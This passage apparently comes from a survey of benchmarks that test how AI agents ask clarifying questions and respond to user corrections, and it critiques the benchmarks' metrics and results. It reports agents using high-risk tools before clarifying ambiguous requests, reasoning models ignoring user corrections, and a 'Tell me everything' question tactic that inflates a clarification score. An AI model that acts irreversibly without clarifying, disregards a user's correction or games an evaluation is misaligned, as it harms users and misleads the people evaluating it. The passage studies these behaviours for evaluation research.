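Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall result, succeeding on 48.6% of tasks. It succeeded on 62% of the infeasible requests, 61% of those needing confirmation and 50% of the underspecified ones, but only 36% of the tasks that combined two or three of these problems. It asked 81% of the expected questions on infeasible requests and 62% on underspecified ones. A likely reason for this gap is that an impossible request often produces an error or an empty search result, while two notes that both fit the description "workout-related"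 produce no warning.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty comes from having to ask. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 12.8% of the tasks when the user refused to tell it anything, 41.8% when it could ask, and 78.1% when it had all the answers from the start. On the original AppWorld tasks, which withhold nothing, it succeeded on 85.3%. The 41.8% reflects a slightly stricter standard than the other figures because the agent also had to ask every expected question. Even so, most of the gap between the altered tasks and the originals comes from failing to get the information or to use it.

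### Search agents that keep searching

An agent that searches the web can easily search again instead of asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests what happens when agents do this. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, and each needs several steps of research. At one to three of these steps, the description fits more than one person, product version or ranking criterion, or contains a factual error. If the agent asks about the problem, the simulated user gives it a clue prepared for that step.

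Tao and colleagues grouped the agents' behaviour on 146 unclear steps by type and compared how often agents got the step right with each type, averaged over nine models.

| What the agent did | Steps it got right |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed without much searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

Repeated searching did worse than a direct guess for eight of the nine models, although the gap was under two points for two of them and several groups had fewer than 30 cases. Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps searching has often already seen several candidates and, though unsure, doesn't ask the user. The comparison can't show that searching caused the worse results, because agents probably searched longest on the hardest steps. The advantage of asking is much larger, but the designers had made sure that a single clue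 would settle each step.

Asking more often did not necessarily mean asking better questions. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 95% of them were on target. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and 79% of its questions were on target. Reminding models that requests might be ambiguous raised average accuracy on the full questions from 28.6% to 33.7% across the ten models with complete results. That gain is small compared with how much ambiguity lowers accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 81% on unambiguous versions of the questions and 41% on the ambiguous ones.

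### Vague, mistaken and unwilling users

In all three of these benchmarks, a good question gets a useful answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when it doesn't. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question and six alternative replies, one of each kind, which makes 6,120 dialogues. The model under test reads the dialogue so far and either asks another question or answers the request. It should answer if the user's reply was precise or if the user refused to say more. In the other four cases, it should ask again.

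| The user's reply | Right move | Average of ten models | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 65.8% | 96.6% | 48.7% |
| Vague | Ask | 77.3% | 36.5% | 95.5% |
| Off the subject | Ask | 83.5% | 60.3% | 94.5% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 78.9% | 42.4% | 97.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 73.3% | 38.8% | 83.7% |
| Refusal | Answer | 44.4% | 72.9% | 14.5% |

The models had the most trouble with refusals because they kept asking. The two models on the right also show that much of the variation comes from a general tendency to ask or to answer, regardless of what the user has said. A model that always asked would be right on four of the six kinds of reply and score 67%, higher than both OpenAI's o3 (64%) and Qwen-2.5-7B (58%).

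Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too few questions, and that this gets worse as a dialogue goes on. Average accuracy falls from 77% on the first turn to 54% on the second. Much of this fall seems to come from the scoring, which apparently counts a dialogue as correct on the second turn only if the model was also right on the first. For o3, the second-turn figure of 46.1% equals its first-turn accuracy (71.8%) multiplied by its average over the six kinds of reply (64.2%), and nearly all the other models fit the same pattern. Taken alone, o3's second decision was correct about 64% of the time, a much smaller drop from 71.8%.

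The rule for refusals suits a chat assistant better than an agent that acts. An assistant can answer and state its assumption, and the user loses little if the assumption is wrong. If the user in the meeting example replies "just do it", an agent that guesses which Sam the user meant may email the wrong one and be unable to take the email back. Luo and colleagues also wrote the user's replies in advance, so the dialogues can't show whether a better question would have drawn a better reply.

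Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT-BENCH*, let the agent's questions affect the reply. They took 200 tasks that involve a database or an operating system and 150 that use web services, keeping only tasks that at least two of three reference models could solve. They then introduced one of four faults into each request:

- Intention: the user's goal is hard to make out. In one case, a question about the stock market comes before the real question, about silver medals.
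- Premise: the request assumes something false, such as a film festival that never took place.
- Parameter: a necessary value is missing. The user asks how often Brazil scored "during the game" without giving the date.
- Expression: the wording is ambiguous, as when "deciding methods" stands for entries whose method is "decision".

The simulated user has one of five personas, drawn from a psychological scheme of decision-making styles. The rational user is a methodical financial analyst, and the intuitive user is a designer who goes by feel. The dependent user defers to the agent, the avoidant user won't commit to an answer, and the spontaneous user replies quickly and impulsively. All five know both the original request and the faulty one, and are told to guide the agent towards the original without adding anything new.

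The scoring protocol, RISE, has four parts. Robustness is the share of an agent's original success rate that it loses when the request is faulty. Intelligence is the number of points the agent gains from being able to ask. Safety is the share of tasks involving high-risk tools in which the agent doesn't use one before clarifying the request. Efficiency is the average number of rounds in successful runs.

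On the database and operating-system tasks, average success across seven models fell from 84% to 41% when a parameter was missing. Letting the agents ask questions raised it to 60%, recovering about 44% of the loss. (Bao and colleagues report two different sets of results for GPT-5.2; these averages use the set that agrees with their robustness figures.) The safety results were worse. When a parameter was missing or a premise was false, agents held off using high-risk tools until they had clarified the request only about 29% of the time.

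On the web-service tasks, the option to ask lowered average success, by 25 points for ambiguous wording. Three models account for nearly all of the drop, although Bao and colleagues describe it as universal. Averaged over the four faults, Llama 4 lost 54 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48 and Qwen3 35, while the other four models lost about one point on average. In the logs that Bao and colleagues examined, one agent began writing malformed tool calls once it had the option to ask, and another gave up after an error without asking anything. The losses therefore seem to come from the longer instructions and the extra output format, and are weak evidence about the users' answers.

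On average, agents succeeded 70% of the time with the spontaneous persona and 57% with the avoidant one, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B did worst with the dependent one. It is unclear how much each persona withholds. The avoidant user's character description calls for vague replies, but the general instructions tell it to guide the agent to the right request, and the model has to resolve this conflict anew each time. Two people identified the personas behind 198 replies with 87% and 81% accuracy. This shows that the styles are recognisable, but not that two agents asking the same avoidant user will learn the same amount.

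### Control against responsiveness

With a fixed script, agents that ask the same question get the same answer, so any difference in their scores comes from the agents. But the script covers only the questions its designers expected. Suppose the agent writes, "I can only find a free room on Friday at one. Is that all right?" A lookup table with a trigger for "start time" might not match this message, and the simulated user would then give its stock reply, telling the agent to go ahead with a meeting the user can't attend.

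A model with the whole specification would probably handle that question well, but it can go wrong in other ways. If it reveals the 2 p.m. limit when the agent has asked only about Sam, the agent scores higher than it deserves. If it forgets the limit and agrees to one o'clock, the agent fails after doing everything right. If it invents a requirement, such as a half-hour meeting, an agent that obeys will fail a check against the original calendar. Chen and colleagues add that a free user may decide for itself when the task is complete, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent or the user caused a failure.

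The restricted model reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. Chen and colleagues read 312 replies from their simulated user and judged only 4 to be wrong. They also ran GPT-5.5 as the agent with three different models as the user, and its score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5%. Seshadri and colleagues saw a wider range of nine points on τ-bench, though with different agents and user models. A range of five points is still larger than the gap of about three points between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 in the main results. Some of the variation may be chance, but a small lead on such a benchmark shouldn't count for much unless it holds with more than one simulated user.

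The restricted model is usually enough for comparing how well several agents spot a known gap, and a lookup table will do if the possible questions are few and predictable. To test how an agent copes with a difficult person, the designers need a simulated user that reacts, and they should then read that user's replies to check what each agent was told.

### Asking for everything at once

The release policy also determines which style of questioning scores well. Suppose the meeting request is missing three details: which Sam, the earliest start time, and whether to keep the video link. An agent that has noticed none of these gaps writes, "Tell me everything I need to know." A cooperative user with the whole specification will list all three. The agent gets the maximum EAR of 1, and its gain per question is also high because it asked only one. Drift-Bench is open to this tactic because its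 simulated user has instructions to lead the agent towards the original request, no matter how poor the question is.

ClarEval's simulated user answers from a lookup table. Li and colleagues note that a general request such as "Can you provide more details?" matches no trigger in the table, so the agent gets only the stock reply. An agent that names all three missing details in one message still gets all three answers and an EAR of 1. This policy rewards an agent for working out what is missing and then asking for all of it at once.

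A stricter rule would forbid compound questions, so that the simulated user gives at most one detail per message. This would stop agents from gaming the score with "Tell me everything," but an agent that had worked out all three gaps would also need three turns to ask about them, and its EAR would fall to (1 + 0.63 + 0.5)/3, or 0.71. An agent that notices each gap only after filling the previous one would get the same score, so EAR would no longer distinguish planning ahead from finding gaps one at a time, as it was meant to. The number of turns would mainly reflect how many details the designers removed, so scores would be comparable only between tasks with the same number missing.

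In most tests, it would be better for the simulated user to give every detail that the agent names, even if it names several in one message, and no others. Separate questions do have some benefit, since Chen and colleagues found that agents that asked several things in one message sometimes matched the answers to the wrong questions. But an agent that makes this mistake will usually fail the task anyway, so the simulated user doesn't need to forbid compound questions to catch it.

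An agent can still send a list of every question it can think of. AppWorld-UL's main score doesn't penalise this, because it counts only whether the agent asked the expected questions. Chen and colleagues argue that many tasks have several valid solutions, so a question outside their list may be reasonable. They separately report the share of each agent's questions that were expected, which was 60% for Claude Opus 4.7. A user might find some of the other 40% sensible and others a waste of time, but the list of pairs doesn't distinguish between them.

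## Corrections sent at a planned moment

A user can correct an agent without waiting for it to ask. To test how agents respond, designers usually write the correction in advance and choose when the simulated user will send it. Every agent then gets the same message, whatever it has done so far.

### Additions, revisions and retractions

InterruptBench, the benchmark of web tasks that Zou and colleagues released in April 2026, uses messages that add a requirement, revise one or retract one. In the meeting example, the three kinds could look like this:

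| Message | Opening request | What the user sends midway |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Move my meeting with Sam to Friday." | "I mean Sam Weber." |
| Revision | "Move my meeting with Sam Ortiz to Friday." | "Sorry, I meant Sam Weber." |
| Retraction | "Move my meeting with Sam Weber to the first free hour after 2 p.m. on Friday." | "It doesn't have to be after two." |

An addition gives the agent the information it would have got by asking a good clarifying question. A revision is harder to interpret, because the user might use the same words to correct a mistake or to announce a change of mind. If the user meant Sam Weber all along, they never wanted Sam Ortiz's meeting moved, and the agent should undo any changes it has made to that meeting. If the user did want Sam Ortiz's meeting moved but has since thought of something more urgent, the agent's early work was right at the time. The user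 may want to keep that work, so the agent might have to ask.

Despite its title, *When Users Change Their Mind*, by Zou and colleagues, simulates users who want the same thing throughout but state it badly at first.

### How InterruptBench writes and times a message

The benchmark starts from 165 tasks that people had already checked. They take place on copies of five websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's management pages and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three faulty opening requests, each with a message that puts it right. The messages had to meet three conditions:

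- Same final answer: the opening request and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the original grader still works.
- Necessity: without the message, the correct answer would be different.
- Natural wording: the message sounds like something a customer would write.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, state the necessity condition formally. A message u is necessary when it changes the correct answer a* to the opening request q, that is, when a*(q) ≠ a*(q, u).

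To time the message, Zou and colleagues first let the agent carry out the faulty request to the end, and they count its actions. They then replay the first 60% of those actions, insert the message and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrives after the twelfth. The user therefore interrupts each agent at the same relative point in its work.

The results take the form of a success curve. For N runs, where run i succeeds τᵢ actions after the message,

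SR(k) = (number of runs with τᵢ ≤ k) / N

Suppose three of four runs succeed, after 3, 8 and 15 actions, and the fourth never does. Then SR(5) is 25%, SR(10) is 50% and SR(30) is 75%.

### How much the message helped

After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% within thirty and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%, while the three open-weight models stayed at about 30% or below. The table compares Opus 4.5's final results with those from runs without the message.

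| Message | Tasks solved without it | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 |
| Revision | 4 of 165 | 89 of 165 |
| Retraction | 50 of 165 | 85 of 165 |

The three kinds have similar success rates with the message, so they differ mainly in how well an agent does without it. An agent that carries out a mistaken request gets the wrong answer, which is why runs without a revision almost always failed. An unnecessary requirement often does no harm. For example, if the first free hour on Friday is at 3 p.m. anyway, the 2 p.m. limit changes nothing.

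This suggests that many of the retractions don't meet the necessity condition. Zou and colleagues also gave agents tasks with up to three messages. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 36% of these tasks after two messages and on 42% after three. If every message were necessary, hardly any run should have succeeded with one still missing. Wu and colleagues used a check that would detect unnecessary corrections. They ran their models on the altered problems without the correction, and the answers almost never matched those to the original problems.

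Even with the message, Opus 4.5 failed 74 of the 165 addition tasks. Some of these failures must come from the difficulty of the tasks, but InterruptBench can't show how many because it has no runs where the agent had the correct request from the start.

### What the message cost

Zou and colleagues pair each interrupted run with the run that had no message, which gives four possible outcomes. For Opus 4.5 and additions, they were:

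| Without the message | With the message | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Succeeded | 70 |
| Succeeded | Succeeded | 21 |
| Failed | Failed | 73 |
| Succeeded | Failed | 1 |

Zou and colleagues used the pairs to test whether agents build on their earlier work after a correction or effectively start again. On these tasks, Opus 4.5 averaged 10.1 actions with the message and 11.1 without it. They conclude that agents need extra text more than extra actions to adapt, and that successful agents often reuse their earlier work.

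The action counts probably don't support this. In the retraction tasks, Opus 4.5 averaged 20.2 actions without the message and 12.1 with it. But 12.1 is 60% of 20.2, so if the second figure covered the whole run, the agent would have stopped as soon as the message arrived. The second figure seems to include only the actions after the message. If so, the whole run averaged about 24 actions, about a fifth more than without the message.

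Comparing interrupted runs with each other avoids the problem. After a revision, Opus 4.5 took about 7 actions in tasks it completed only with the message, and about 18 in tasks it failed either way. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 8 and 21. The failed tasks may have been harder, but the success curves also rise quickly for about ten actions and then flatten. If an agent is still working long after that point, the correction has probably not helped, and the user has good reason to step in again.

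### A new plan or a repair

The messages in InterruptBench only supply information. Zou and colleagues write that these messages "do not invalidate progress already made", although they present the benchmark as one in which actions have lasting effects. In their example, an agent is comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user says that the trip starts at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated. This failure is worth testing for because an agent can acknowledge a correction without applying it. But the old route had affected nobody, so the agent only had to edit a form.

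The meeting example shows what this leaves out. Suppose the user asks to move the meeting with Sam Ortiz but means Sam Weber. The agent's first run takes five actions: it searches the calendar, opens Sam Ortiz's meeting, looks for a free hour on Friday, moves the meeting and reports back. At 60%, the correction arrives after the third action, before the move. The agent then opens Sam Weber's meeting and moves it, succeeding at k = 2.

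Now suppose the agent had moved Sam Ortiz's meeting with its second action and used the third to check the result. The correction still arrives at 60%, but Sam Ortiz already has an email with the wrong time, so the agent has to repair that mistake as well as move Sam Weber's meeting. If the grader checks only Sam Weber's meeting, an agent that leaves Sam Ortiz's on Friday will pass, and will have a better success curve because it skipped the repair. A grader that compares the whole calendar would detect the unrepaired mistake.

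The percentage of a run that has passed is therefore a poor guide to what the agent has already done to the outside world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a run with 98 actions, only two of which changed anything external. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. A correction at 60% could come before both changes or after both. InterruptBench measures how well an agent changes its plan, so a high score is weak evidence that the agent can undo a mistaken action.

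### Early and late messages

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) varied the timing of the message in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They took 84 of the incomplete requests from LHAW and inserted the missing text at five points in the run, set relative to the average length of a run with the complete request. They also ran each task with the complete request and with no message. The complete-request runs provide an upper limit, which InterruptBench lacks. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

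| Benchmark and missing information | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, a message about the goal helped very little by the middle of the run. These runs take only 6 to 20 actions, so a message at 10% of the run arrives at the first or second action, which would explain why it works almost as well as a complete request. Gulati and colleagues conclude that sending any message after the midpoint is worse than sending none. Their results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this, since the messages in the table raised success by 12 to 25 points even at 90%. The apparent harm on MCP-Atlas is also small,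 given that each row is based on only 18 to 28 task-model pairs.

To explain why messages lose value, Gulati and colleagues propose an upper bound:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If a message would have added 40 points at the start, and half of the actions so far depend on the missing information, the message can now add at most 20. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. This would be true of sending an email, but an agent that repairs code can rewrite its changes before handing them in. That may be why, on SWE-Bench Pro, a message about the goal at 70% still recovered 35 of the 37 points the agents had lost. The delay still wasted work. The number of early actions with no counterpart in the runs with complete requests rose from 0.7 at the earliest point to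 10.4 at the latest.

Agents that could choose when to ask questions tended to ask late. In 100 sessions per model on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked any.

Zou and colleagues also varied when they sent their message. Opus 4.5 did better when it came later, and its score rose from 47% at the 20% mark to 57% at the 80% mark. They also report that smaller models do worse when the message is late, but this claim is unreliable because their table appears to contain copying errors. Haiku 4.5's results at the last three positions are identical to DeepSeek-V3.1's on all five websites.

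A late correction can fail even if the agent has not yet acted. Wu and colleagues gave models altered problems in mathematics and programming, then inserted the correction while the model was still reasoning. Accuracy fell by as much as 60% when the correction came late. The models often treated the correction as unreliable and went back to the original wording, despite instructions to expect updates. In one programming problem, the correction changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1, and the model kept returning to the original version.

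Part of this doubt may come from the correction arriving in the middle of the model's own reasoning. Adding a sentence there, in the model's voice, to confirm that the user had sent the correction removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder problems. Wu and colleagues worked mainly with small open-weight models, because the makers of closed models don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can stick to a line of reasoning it has started, which is a reason to correct an agent early, in addition to avoiding lost time and irreversible actions.

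### Corrections, interruptions and questions on the desktop

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, June 2026) compares planned corrections with other kinds of exchange. The benchmark has 152 interactive tasks in desktop software, including drawing, video editing and 3D design programs. The simulated user sends its next planned message when the agent asks a question, when the agent says it has finished, or after a set number of steps. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 27.6% of the interactive tasks and Kimi-K2.6 on 25.7%. On the 386 tasks with a single fixed instruction, they succeeded on 31.6% and 33.8% respectively, but those tasks include many simple ones, so the difference doesn't measure how much interaction lowers success rates.

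Both models did best on the 17 tasks built around an explicit correction, worse on the 21 with an interruption, and worst on the 32 where they had to ask for missing information. Wang and colleagues suggest that a concrete correction needs only a local edit, while an interruption forces the agent to revise its plan. The gap between corrections and interruptions is uncertain, because one task changes the score of a 17-task group by about six points and the groups contain different work. The poor results on clarification are easier to believe because they come from a larger group and agree with other benchmarks in which agents seldom ask.

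A fixed number of steps is also a crude way to time an interruption. In one video task, the user asks for a horizontal teaser, then changes this to a vertical one at step 3. In the run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent was still looking for the video editor, so it had nothing to change, whereas a faster agent might have started on the horizontal version. The run ended successfully after 133 steps, some of them spent installing the editor. In a drawing task, the user asks at step 5 for a new page size and footer, and the earlier changes to the title and background still apply. Like the messages in InterruptBench, this request adds work without making the agent undo any.

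### Measuring how soon an agent responds

A success curve shows when the agent finishes the corrected task, but not when it first took the correction into account. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures this in 315 customer-service tasks for a bank, a shop and an airline. The simulated customer works through a planned list of goals, such as reviewing transactions and then disputing a charge. After each change of goal, the grader counts how many turns the agent takes to acknowledge the new goal, to first call a relevant tool, and to achieve the goal. If the customer changes goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

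Separating the three times can show where an agent gets stuck. An agent with times of 1, 8 and 9 understood the change at once but was slow to act on it, while one with times of 7, 8 and 9 took most of its time to notice the change.

The headline recovery rate leaves out most of this detail. A change counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person, so an agent that replies "Of course, let me look into that" and then does nothing useful still counts as having recovered. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of the changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79%, but Claude had the higher task score (70% against 60%). Rana and colleagues also highlight a rate of 49% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on these tasks, but they say in their appendix that they lacked the credits to measure it.

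Many of the goal changes are also not corrections. In Rana and colleagues' sample conversation, the plan is for the customer to have a card unlocked and then dispute a charge, but the customer asks for both in the first message, so the agent has no change to notice. Even when the second request comes later, the first remains valid, and the agent can complete both without revising anything it has done.

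## Corrections that respond to the agent's work

A real correction usually responds to what the agent has just done, unlike a message sent at a planned moment. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers object to an agent's work, using almost 18,000 coding sessions with more than 229,000 user messages. The sessions came from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their conversations with agents such as Claude Code.

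Baumann and colleagues call a user's objection pushback and distinguish three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead. In a failure report, the user says that the result doesn't work. Users can also interrupt an agent while it is working. One developer asked an agent to update a README file, stopped it when it began running installation commands, and repeated the request word for word.

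In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted in another 4.5%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Users stepped in about 16 times as often as the agent asked. So a test in which the simulated user only answers questions leaves out most of the ways developers steer an agent.

These rates are rough. The model that labelled whether each message was pushback agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 messages. It was also told to count messages from users who had changed their minds as pushback, so the agent was not necessarily wrong in half of all turns. The 3% seems to include only questions asked through Claude Code's dedicated question tool, not those written as ordinary text. The developers were also early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

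Many interruptions came just before the agent acted. Of the interrupted turns, 14.7% ended at the step where Claude Code leaves its planning mode to begin work, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

### Why a recording can't be replayed word for word

Each real correction on record responds to what the recorded agent did, so it may not fit what a new agent does. This is a problem for the simplest test, which would send the many recorded corrections to a new agent in their original order. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of a user who objects because the agent committed a code change too early. An agent that waits for approval should never get that message.

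Suppose that in a recording of the meeting example, the agent moves Sam Ortiz's meeting and the user writes, "No, Sam Weber. Put the other one back." The agent then moves Sam Weber's meeting to one o'clock, and the user writes, "Not before two." If a new agent starts by asking which Sam the user means, the recorded reply names Sam Weber but also tells the agent to put back a meeting it never moved. If the new agent picks Sam Weber and three o'clock without asking, neither recorded objection applies. If the new agent drops the video link from the invitation, the recording contains no objection to that, because the first agent kept the link.

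Replaying the messages would therefore favour agents that behave like the recorded one, since only they would get messages that make sense. To avoid this, designers let part of the user's side depend on what each agent does, and fix the rest in advance so that agents face comparable tests.

### A terse user who reads the code

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task and the user's character fixed. The benchmark, released in June 2026, has 75 coding tasks, 25 from each of three existing benchmarks that give the agent complete instructions. The simulated user has those instructions and plays an "Expert Nitpicker", the most common type of user in SWE-chat. This user keeps to one goal and makes short, exact corrections.

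The simulated user opens with a brief request and accepts almost any plan. Once the agent has committed a first version, the user searches and reads the changed files, but it can't run tests. It then points out one problem, waits for the next version and points out another. When the user is satisfied, the agent submits its work and the original benchmark's grader scores it. In one sample run, the agent adds a feature to a networking library. The user first asks for a different constructor, then for different configuration fields, counters and a method for opening a stream, each in a separate message.

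If the agent asks several unrelated questions at once, the simulated user answers only one. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) uses the same persona and adds a validator that checks the quality of the conversation.

The strongest models solved far fewer tasks with the simulated user than with complete instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Both also took more than three times as many steps with the simulated user.

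Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how much of the user's goal the agents had discovered. GPT 5.5 divided each task into 6 to 18 yes-or-no requirements, with weights adding up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the agent's plan and every later version of its code. In one task, the user wanted a library catalogue to match imported authors by external identifiers. From the same short request, GPT 5.5 wrote a plan that scored 96 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote one that scored 19. Almost all models scored lower on their first code than on their plans, partly because Sonnet graded plans more leniently. By the end, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 averaged more than 90 points.

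An agent can average above 90 and still solve only a quarter of the tasks, because the code has to pass every test. If a task has 12 requirements and the agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 12 only 28% of the time.

GPT 5.5 also labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misinterpretations made up about 14%. Most of the rest were requirements the agent never received (about 12%) or new changes that broke earlier work. In one run with an unstated requirement, the tests called a function with one argument, but the simulated user had only described a version with two.

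The 12% is a share of labels, and a run can have several. If every failed run got at least one label, at least 12% of the failed runs involved a requirement that the user never stated. Raghavendra and colleagues regard these cases as probable errors in the test. But some may be the agent's fault, since Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could say more.

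### What caused the drop

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, who tells the agent the requirements when it asks, and changed the model that played the terse user. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. Claude Opus 4.7 played the user in the second and third columns of results. The headline figures average the last two columns.

| Agent | Complete instructions | Neutral user | Terse user (Opus 4.7) | Terse user (GPT 5.5) |
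|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The terse persona explains only a small part of the drop. Averaged over the five agents, success fell by 12 points when a neutral user replaced the complete instructions, and by another 3.4 points when Opus 4.7 played a terse user. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain much of the 12-point drop either, since the neutral user in the sample conversation gives a full specification in the opening message.

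Length alone is also an unlikely explanation. GPT 5.5 revealed the requirements over more messages than Opus 4.7, which raised the average number of exchanges with Opus 4.8 from about 7 to 12. Yet Opus 4.8 solved more tasks in these longer runs, and the average over all five agents rose by about two points. The many forgotten requirements suggest that long conversations do some harm, but a more thorough user may offset it. Raghavendra and colleagues say that this thoroughness improves the agents' results, although only two of the five did better with GPT 5.5 as the user.

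Unstated requirements could account for a larger share. Opus 4.8 failed about 73% of its runs. If 12% of those failed only because the user left something out, these omissions lowered its score by about 9 points, more than a third of its 24-point drop. The true figure may be lower, because the 12% is calculated across all five agents, including Kimi K2.6 with its early submissions.

The setup itself may also explain some of the fall from about 50% to 25%. A simulated user that restates a task can lose an exact name that the tests require, and the agent has to save a plan, commit each revision and seek approval. A control run could measure these effects by having the simulated user paste in the original instructions word for word and approve whatever the agent returns. Without that comparison, the fall shows how much harder the whole arrangement is, but it is weak evidence of how well agents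 respond to corrections.

### Recorded messages with triggers

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the recordings. It turns 109 of 11,260 real coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat, into tasks. The researchers kept only sessions with several user messages, code they could restore to its original state and a result they could check locally, and dropped those whose main result depended on private accounts or live services. The remaining sessions, fewer than 1% of the total, were mostly clear pieces of work with a definite outcome.

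For each task, the simulator has a list of the real user's later requests and the conditions that led to each one. After every agent turn, it reads a summary of the agent's work and decides whether to reply. By default, it stays silent and the agent continues. If a condition holds, it asks a question, redirects the agent, adds a requirement or tells the agent to check something outside the conversation. The recorded requests remain available after a silent turn.

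In the meeting example, the simulator would send "No, Sam Weber" only if the agent had chosen Sam Ortiz. An agent that chooses Sam Weber never gets this message, which solves one of the problems with replaying a recording. But the list still has no objection to a missing video link. Kim and colleagues compared several simulators and found that in 96% of replays, SWE-Together's let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. Kim and colleagues' own simulator stores what the user wanted and what made them object, so it can write a new objection when an agent makes a new mistake.

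To check whether the simulated user kept to the original requests, Wu, Zhao and colleagues compute its Intent Coverage:

Intent Coverage = 0.70 × recall + 0.30 × precision

Recall measures how fully the simulated user expressed the original requests, and precision measures how well its messages stayed within their scope. Suppose the real user made four equally important requests. The simulated user expresses three of them and sends five messages, four of which are within scope. Recall is then 0.75 and precision 0.80, so Intent Coverage is about 0.77.

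Six of the seven models tested as agents scored between 0.70 and 0.72, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.68. The narrow range suggests that the simulator treated the models similarly, but it doesn't show that real users would have treated them the same way the simulator did. Recall was 0.71 to 0.74, so the simulated users left out roughly a quarter of what the real users had asked for. Some of these omissions were probably right, because a good agent may do something before the user has to ask. Intent Coverage falls both when a request is no longer needed and when the simulator wrongly omits it.

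A second measure, User Correction, counts how much steering the agent needed:

User Correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A user corrects the agent by telling it that its work is wrong or incomplete, and nudges it by only hinting at a problem. Two corrections and one nudge give the agent a score of 2.2. The table compares this score with the success rate, which is the share of runs whose final code scored at least 0.85 on a weighted list of goals.

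| Agent | Successful runs | User Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that stronger agents need less correction, and the two columns have a correlation of −0.92. The agents at the top and bottom of the table account for most of that correlation. Among the four agents ranked second to fifth, the two weaker ones needed slightly fewer corrections. A low correction score can also mean that the simulator had no message that fit the agent's mistake.

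User Correction also doesn't measure whether an agent acted on the corrections it received. An agent that makes two mistakes and fixes each one immediately gets the same score as an agent that makes one mistake that the user has to correct twice. To measure recovery, a test would have to record whether each correction led to the change the user wanted.

### A fixed pool of facts and a changing user

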